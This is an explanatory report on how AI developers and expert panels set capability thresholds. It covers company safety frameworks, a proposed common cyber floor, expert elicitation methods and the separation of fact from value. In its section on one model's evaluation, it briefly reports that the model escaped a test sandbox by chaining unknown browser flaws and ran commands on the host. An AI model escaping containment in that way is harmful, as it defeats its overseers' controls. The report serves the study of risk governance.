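# Expert panels, Delphi studies and other procedures for setting AI capability thresholds

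## What capability thresholds are and why experts are asked to set them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model needs additional safeguards or restrictions. The companies that build the most capable models use these thresholds to decide when a model's abilities, for instance in biology or in breaking into computers, require them to guard it more closely against theft, limit who may use it, or stop developing it. Tests show how well a model performs tasks, but someone, usually a specialist in the field, still has to judge what level of performance is dangerous. Examiners and radiation-protection bodies were working on how to question specialists and combine their answers into a single threshold long before AI companies were.

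### Thresholds, risk limits and red lines

A company sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. According to METR, the steps include tighter security for a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model), safeguards on deployment, and a halt to development if the safeguards are insufficient. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, according to a count cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

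OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outside users, and must protect it to a matching security standard. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging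 Face breach* (2026).

The definition is careful but contains no number. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much access to a model increases a person's or group's chance of success. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices would succeed without the model and 8 in 100 with it. Two readers of the framework could disagree in good faith about whether that increase is "meaningful".

A risk threshold instead limits the harm itself, expressed as a probability and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The distinction between capability and risk thresholds follows an older one between hazard, the capacity to cause harm, and risk, which also includes how likely and how severe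 the harm is in given conditions. For example, a model that anyone can freely download poses a different risk from the same model offered only through a monitored service, even though its abilities are the same.

A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proponents consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted, and that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability and its accompanying safeguards, while others mean the ability alone. The narrower sense of "capability threshold" is more useful for questioning experts, because a biologist may know a great deal about what a novice could do with a model's help without knowing how to secure a data centre.

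### The Seoul commitments

Some companies had thresholds before any government asked for them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates its first policy to September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those that followed within months. The practice became an international commitment in May 2024, when the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. According to the UK government, 16 companies had signed them. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

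The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would state the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. Under the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies should define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

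The text gives companies no method for finding the level. A company may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. The text does not name the trusted actors, and it includes no procedure for questioning them and no standard for an adequate explanation. Governments had no method ready either. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

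Two years on, Anterola and colleagues judged that companies had produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". The specialists Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but had no consensus on what kind.

### From a test result to a line

A full justification of a capability threshold would have to connect what the model can do, what that lets somebody do, how much harm follows, and how much harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then use a risk model to work back to the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. The company would make its day-to-day decisions by this capability threshold, because ability is easier to measure than risk. To make thresholds usable in testing, researchers at Google DeepMind map each one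 to a concrete score on a set of test tasks, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

The middle of this chain has a simple arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm that a success causes. They work out the product twice, with and without help from AI, and add up the differences over all kinds of attack. For attacks that go through several stages, *P* is itself a product. Each stage has a probability of success given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and the attack fails if any stage fails.

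Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on one estimate, as a hypothetical example shows. An attack has three stages with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so 2% of attempts succeed. With 1,000 attempts a year and $5 million of harm per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance at the last stage to 0.15. Now 3% of attempts succeed and the expected harm is $225 million a year, of which the model accounts for $125 million. If the tolerable increase is $100 million, the model exceeds the threshold. If the chance at the last stage rises only to 0.125, the increase is $87.5 million and the model stays below it. Experts could easily differ by that much about a stage that nobody has observed.

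Some factors in such a calculation are supported by much more data than others, and model ability is the best measured. For cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues draw on repeatable tests in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network from end to end in 32 steps, but they warn that success in these tests does not directly estimate success in real crime. In biology, the quick tests are no longer informative. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of them, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that the risk is high.

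It is harder to measure what the ability lets a person achieve, because the direct method is a trial in which people attempt the work with and without the model. Anthropic supported one such trial in a laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic also says these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

Estimates of harm vary widely even for cybercrime, which is well documented. Anterola and colleagues take as their baseline an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion in damage worldwide per year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, roughly a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures measure different things, and a threshold calibrated to reported losses alone would badly understate the stakes. For biological weapons,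 Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number. The rest of their cyber model, including the success probabilities, the attack volumes and the effect of releasing an AI model more or less openly, rests on their own illustrative assumptions. They write that a mature version would replace these with incident data, test results, audits of safeguards, and expert estimates made under the IDEA protocol, in which specialists investigate, discuss, estimate and have their answers aggregated without having to agree.

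By contrast, no experiment could determine how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" covered by its framework as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola and colleagues' summary. Each figure reflects a decision about what counts as grave enough, and whether technical specialists have any special standing to make that decision is disputed.

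### Why companies cannot wait for the data

Better studies would narrow some of these gaps, but for the gravest harms the most telling evidence would be the harm itself. Shah and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": developers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make them necessary. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with earlier tools. Such a harm has no past frequency from which to calculate a rate. Specialists can still reason from similar cases, such as how often trained people fail at a laboratory step, and companies ask them to do so.

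Companies need judgment again when they apply a threshold they have already set. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in preparation, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on its test results "in addition to expert assessments". After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but the framework gives no figure for "many". Anthropic had similar trouble in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling this out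 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Some of this difficulty comes from the drafting, because when a panel leaves "many" or "meaningful" undefined, whoever later interprets the test results must decide what the word means.

### Ways of asking

The general name for a planned procedure that obtains judgments, often probabilities, from specialists is expert elicitation. Companies, researchers and public bodies have several ways of getting expert opinion into a threshold, some of them much less planned than others:

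- In internal expert consultation, a company drafts its own thresholds and asks specialists of its choosing for advice.
- In Delphi-style elicitation, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers in further rounds.
- In exam-style standard setting, judges work out the cut score, the score that separates pass from fail, by imagining a candidate who only just belongs on the upper side; for AI, that candidate is a borderline model, one that barely has the capability in question.
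- Surveys and public consultations collect the views of many people, usually without any discussion among them.
- In a scientists' statement, researchers put their names to a list of red lines.
- A standing expert body, of the kind that classifies carcinogens or recommends radiation limits, works under fixed rules for years and revises its conclusions as evidence comes in.

Any of these procedures will produce a threshold if the organisers want one, so the fact that experts took part is weak evidence that the threshold is in the right place. Defensibility and reproducibility are better tests. A threshold is defensible if a critic who can see the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind it finds no mistake that would move it. It is reproducible if another competent panel, given the same question and evidence, would set it in about the same place.

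A threshold can pass one test and fail the other. Several panels may agree closely because their members trained in the same few laboratories and share an error. In the invented example, one panel may have good reasons to put the last stage at 0.15 and another to put it at 0.125, yet they reach opposite verdicts on the same model. How closely panels need to agree depends on the models being judged. A gap between two panels' thresholds does no harm while every model is clearly above both or clearly below both, but abilities rise with each release, and eventually a model will fall between them.

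## How AI companies set their thresholds now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own capability thresholds, and people inside each company decide whether a model has reached one. Outside specialists test models and give advice, but they have no vote. The three companies differ mainly in who must approve a decision and how much outsiders can learn about it.

### Who writes and approves a threshold

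OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI says its staff take advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". A panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

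Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose any changes to the thresholds. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint part of the board.

Anthropic's thresholds have weaker consequences than they once did. The company originally committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. For each threshold, the current policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable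 model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest account of how a threshold is set. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the threshold, which it calls a critical capability level, as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. The framework is much vaguer about who makes the decisions. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each update, and an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. A commentary on the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside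 accountability. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### How expert opinions become a finding

Companies use red teams, groups of specialists who probe a model to find out what a hostile user could do with it. In a procedure that might be called red-team consensus, several specialists test the model or study the results, and the company combines their separate judgments into a finding on whether the model has reached a threshold.

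OpenAI documents the steps in the most detail. Every model covered by its framework first takes automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts, consultations, laboratory studies or tests by another organisation. It can also choose to ask independent specialists for an opinion on the evidence. Its finding is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework has no voting rule, no weights for different experts and no minimum number of experts. If the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it.

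At Anthropic, internal specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. They collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set an "alert threshold", which a model should trigger before it reaches the critical level. When a model triggers it, staff judge how close the model is to the critical level and involve internal and external experts "as needed". Neither company sets out a formula for combining the opinions.

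"Consensus" therefore overstates the agreement involved, and the missing rule for combining opinions can affect the result more than the opinions themselves. Suppose that two of five red-teamers believe a model can carry out a certain attack and three believe it cannot. A company that follows the majority will conclude that the model is below the threshold, while one that asks whether it can rule out the ability will probably treat the threshold as reached.

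Outsiders rarely learn of such a split. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to publish dissenting views. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The subjects it covers include outside expert input.

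Anthropic has the most extensive provisions for handling disagreement. When it commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers receive a nearly unredacted copy and publish their comments, including any key claims they dispute and why. Anthropic restricts what they publish only to protect confidentiality. It must commission such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. According to Anthropic's change log, since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Disagreements among Anthropic's own specialists go to the executives, the board and the trustees.

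### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 illustrates how much depends on the burden of proof. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on preliminary tests from the previous few days. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts whose assessments it had used, say how many there were, or explain how it had combined their views with the test results.

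The framework has no category for a model that might be Critical. Under it, staff are meant to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. OpenAI went further and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. OpenAI therefore responded to "cannot rule out" with much of what it would have done after a positive finding. This seems right for a threshold at this level, because a false alarm delays the company by some weeks, whereas a missed warning could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. The drawback is that the finding gives little information about what the model can do.

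The April 2025 framework also lacked safeguard standards for a model that reached Critical. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before that happened, and the safeguard listed for that level was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate standards. OpenAI disclosed its rewrite of the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

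More evidence then led to a positive finding where there had been doubt. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the evaluations included expert-led tests as well as benchmarks. In one test, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and chained them to escape a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and run commands on the host computer. In another, it combined flaws in a hardened operating system to gain higher privileges. Unlike the August announcement, these tests provide concrete results that a reader can compare with the definition.

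Applying the threshold still requires some interpretation. The written threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, it described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is plainer but a little looser, since a person might guide some of the steps. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The model's system card, the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release, also puts Astra at Critical. OpenAI (2026) has updated the card several times since. At first, only a group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, as OpenAI had announced before the release.

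OpenAI has since described its safety reviews in more flexible terms. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it checks at each stage of development whether its protections are sufficient, and that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

### The same danger in different words

The wording of a threshold matters at least as much as the procedure for applying it. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' cyber thresholds in July 2026 while trying to harmonise them. The table paraphrases the current texts.

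| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None stated |
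| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it automates attacks that defenders can easily repel. But Anterola and colleagues judge that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and they think a common standard is feasible at this level. They see no prospect of one at OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its policy, then dropped the category in version 3.0, and the category is still absent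 from the July 2026 version.

Anthropic and OpenAI both include numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research, but the numbers differ. One route to Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is an improvement of a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Setting aside the different baselines, a tripling of the rate of progress would meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number and requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

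Policies vary even more outside these three companies. METR's comparison also covers Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary of it, nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, so these counts predate Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause.

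### A proposed common floor

Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds puts pressure on others to follow. The companies' own policies partly support this concern. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

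As a remedy, they propose a common floor, a minimum threshold that every company would measure in the same way and could tighten but not relax. For cyber, they propose a series of floors for increasingly autonomous attacks. The lowest uses the simulated corporate network with its 32-step attack. A model would trigger extra safeguards if, given 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per attempt, it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had done so before 2026. In results from that year, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, which would have made them the first models above the floor.

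This line has the advantage that nobody has to defend a particular percentage. Anterola and colleagues also want to avoid a verdict that depends on one lucky attempt, so they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, to be above zero. This requirement doesn't prevent such a verdict, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. With one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end of a 95% interval is about 0.25%.

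The number of attempts also matters a great deal, and they leave it to be fixed in advance. If a model's true success rate is 5%, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The budget has a similar effect, because models improved by up to 59% when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An expert panel would still have to choose both numbers, and a stricter or more lenient choice would move the floor.

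The proposal's harm calculation is much weaker than the floor itself. Under its central assumptions, open public access to a model would add about $67 billion of expected harm a year, so a company would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of its open-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion. These results depend on illustrative values, but the lowest floor does not depend on these results. For biology, where the evidence was judged too thin for a number, the proposal uses the same method to list what is missing, which is more useful than an invented figure.

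No organisation could currently enforce a shared minimum standard. California's law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, however lenient it is.

### What industry groups contribute

The best-known cross-company group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports, which Google DeepMind cites among the influences on its framework. OpenAI says it may use feedback from the Forum, among other bodies, when deciding which capabilities to track. Companies can use the Forum to compare methods and vocabulary, but its founding members' thresholds still differ in the ways described above, and none of the three frameworks adopts a number from it.

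By December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman were proposing that the industry agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They also want proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level. They would base the levels on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance on average has a perplexity of 8.

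Perplexity has serious problems as a basis for a common threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from reasoning in steps. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI published because they come from its internal code. A perplexity score also does not directly show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, so experts would still have to decide which score is dangerous. The proposal leaves open how the threshold would be enforced.

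### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The practical reasons for doing this work in-house are access, speed and secrecy. Company staff can test a model before anyone else has it, in a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Google DeepMind can use information about its own progress to judge whether AI is speeding up research. OpenAI reached its August finding on Astra within days, while Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days. Some of the evidence is also sensitive. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm, and OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

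These are good reasons for companies to measure their own models, but much weaker reasons for companies to set the thresholds. A panel can decide months before a model exists how much help to a novice is too much, and its members do not need the model's weights to do so. Secrecy is the most serious obstacle, since a biologist may need sensitive details to judge what a novice could do, but governments already clear outside specialists to see such material.

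The conflict of interest is also most direct when a company chooses its own thresholds. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have a decisive role in both the risk assessment and the release, and a strict threshold can delay a product. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public bears the risk and that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. It points to food and medicines, for which independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable. The paper adds that industry groups are not necessarily independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check compliance, and the expert survey it cites offers some support for this view.

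Astra is evidence against the crudest form of this objection, since OpenAI declared a threshold reached to its own disadvantage, but it does not settle whether the threshold was in the right place. The companies partly accept this concern. Altman and Brockman hold that society must decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. For its own reviews, it excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers with close personal ties to anyone there. It calls the whole arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

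## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

Anyone who asks at what level of capability a model becomes too dangerous is asking both how much harm the capability would cause and how much harm is acceptable for the benefits. The first is a question of fact, even when nobody can measure the answer, and the second is a question of value. A virologist knows far more than most people about what a novice could do with a model's help, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide how many deaths would be acceptable in exchange for faster medical research.

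Suppose a panel estimates, for each of three levels of model ability, the yearly chance that people with access to a model at that level cause a disaster that kills 10,000.

| Level of ability | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Level 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Level 3 | 4 in 1,000 | 40 |

The capability threshold belongs at Level 3 if the tolerable chance is 2 in 1,000, and at Level 2 if it is 0.8 in 1,000. The facts are the same in both cases, so the experts could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about the threshold.

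When a panel votes directly on the threshold, the vote count doesn't show whether experts disagree about the chance of harm or about how much risk to tolerate. One expert who votes for Level 2 may put the chance of harm there at 1 in 1,000 and be willing to tolerate only 0.8 in 1,000. Another who votes the same way may tolerate 2 in 1,000 but put the chance at 3 in 1,000. New evidence about the chance could change the second expert's vote but perhaps not the first's.

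### The Denver bullet dispute

The best-known attempt to separate questions of fact from questions of value concerned police ammunition. In the mid-1970s the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, arguing that these often failed to stop an attacker. They proposed hollow-point bullets, which have a cavity in the tip and expand on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points caused needless injury. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned the police from using them.

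People across the United States were having the same argument, and they also disagreed about the facts. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, opponents cited reports of worse wounds and danger to bystanders, while some medical examiners found no difference in the wounds from different bullets.

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described what happened next in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1976. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and the city's politicians asked them which bullet was best. Hammond and Adelman saw this question as the underlying problem. Which bullet is best depends on how much an officer's safety matters compared with a suspect's injuries, so any expert who answered was setting social policy without saying so.

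The researchers divided the work in three:

1. **Values.** Officials and citizens rated the acceptability of hypothetical bullets. The descriptions gave each bullet's stopping effectiveness, the severity of the injuries it caused and its threat to bystanders, but no ballistic details. From these ratings the researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to each effect.
2. **Facts.** Specialists in firearms and wound ballistics judged real bullets on the same three effects. Nobody asked them which bullet the police should use.
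3. **Combination.** A formula multiplied the experts' scores by the weights and added them up.

With every score arranged so that higher is better, the formula is

$$A = w_1 S + w_2 I + w_3 B$$

where *A* is a bullet's acceptability, *S* its stopping effectiveness, *I* its mildness of injury, *B* its safety for bystanders, and the *w*s are the weights. With invented scores, it is easy to see what the weights do. Bullet X scores 80, 40 and 60, and bullet Y scores 60, 70 and 60. With equal weights Y wins by 63.3 to 60. If stopping effectiveness has half the total weight and the other effects a quarter each, X wins by 65 to 62.5.

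The method of calculating the weights from ratings, rather than asking for them directly, came from Hammond's wider work. FABBS's *Kenneth Hammond, PhD*, a tribute to the Colorado psychologist, describes his theory that people facing uncertainty must rely on several fallible indicators. People often cannot report accurately how much each indicator influences them, but their judgments of particular cases show it.

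The participants in Denver disagreed on how to weight the three effects, so the final calculation weighted them equally. It identified a hollow-point bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one then in use, and less likely to cause severe injury or endanger bystanders. The city council accepted the bullet and the police adopted it.

The city was lucky that the chosen bullet beat the old one on all three effects, so every participant had a reason to prefer it whatever weights they favoured. The experts' work had shown that stopping power and severe injury did not always go together, although both sides had assumed they did. Capability thresholds will rarely allow a choice that is better in every respect, because lowering a threshold usually increases safety and reduces benefits. Separating the questions would still show where participants disagreed, but some of them would have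 to accept a threshold they did not want.

The procedure also left some value judgments to its organisers. Using equal weights was a compromise rather than a neutral choice, and whoever chose the three effects decided that others, such as public trust in the police, would not count. Even so, Denver's method made these choices visible, and a critic could rerun the calculation with different weights. Hammond and two colleagues later argued more generally in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that when people do not handle uncertainty by explicit methods, they confuse fact with value, waste what they know and quarrel unnecessarily.

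### Risk assessment and risk management

US regulators faced the same problem with toxic chemicals. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Many agencies then adopted this distinction. Managers may consider costs, politics and public concerns, but assessors should not let these affect their estimates.

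The committee split risk assessment into four steps, which transfer fairly well to AI:

- **Hazard identification** asks whether an agent can cause the harm at all. For AI, this means asking whether a model's help could contribute to, say, a biological attack. Some bodies, including the one that classifies carcinogens, stop at this step.
- **Dose-response assessment** asks how the harm grows with the dose. The counterpart of the dose is the model's level of ability.
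- **Exposure assessment** asks how many people receive which doses. For AI, it covers how many people with harmful intentions could use the model, and under what safeguards.
- **Risk characterisation** combines the other steps into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, with its uncertainties.

The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management but advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. Assessors who never talk to the people making the decision can easily answer questions that are irrelevant to it.

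The committee also admitted that questions of fact and value cannot be fully separated. Assessors often have to choose between methods without enough scientific evidence to settle the choice, such as when they infer the effect of a small dose on people from a large dose in rats. The committee recommended written guidelines for these choices, so that assessors would not make them case by case with the result in mind. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later National Research Council committee went further and argued that the people affected should help frame the questions before the analysis starts. The Denver case fits this approach, since officials and citizens weighed the effects they cared about and the experts then had to provide figures for those effects.

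### The objection from inductive risk

Some philosophers doubt that experts can keep values out of their work even in principle. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we rightly demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

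This bears directly on findings about AI models. If a missed danger costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, it makes sense to treat a model as dangerous when the probability *p* that it has the capability satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

A tester who considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm would call a model dangerous when the probability of danger is above 5%. For a tester who considers it 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. If both put the probability at 3%, they will reach opposite verdicts, though neither has made a mistake about the model.

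Deciding who bears the burden of proof also involves a value judgment. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981), by the sociologist Allan Mazur, describes a hypothetical panel of scientific judges hearing a dispute over whether apple juice is harmful. Showing that something has no effect is intrinsically hard, so the side that has to prove its case starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI made this kind of value judgment about Astra when it treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act.

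The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that experts need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability, say 3%, and let somebody else choose the cut-off, so they do not have to make the largest value judgment themselves. A probability is also more useful to a decision-maker than a verdict of "not dangerous", because it still applies if the cut-off changes.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 3%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, which raises the same problem again. This may be logically right, but the objection is less serious in practice. An expert who is unsure between 2% and 4% can say so, and a reader can check whether the difference would change the decision.

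Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that scientists make judgment calls long before they reach a conclusion, and that each call can err towards overstating or understating the risk. In one of her cases, pathologists had to decide which liver samples from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, showed cancer. An industry-sponsored panel re-examined the same slides years later and counted fewer cancers. A probability calculated from such counts therefore depends on the pathologists' choices.

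AI testers make similar judgments when they decide whether an attack counts as a success if the model needed a hint, or whether a laboratory protocol with one repairable error is good enough to help a novice. Reporting a probability does not remove these choices. Testers can limit their effect by setting a rule for doubtful cases before seeing the results, and by giving the figure under both a strict and a lenient rule. If both figures fall on the same side of the cut-off, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision.

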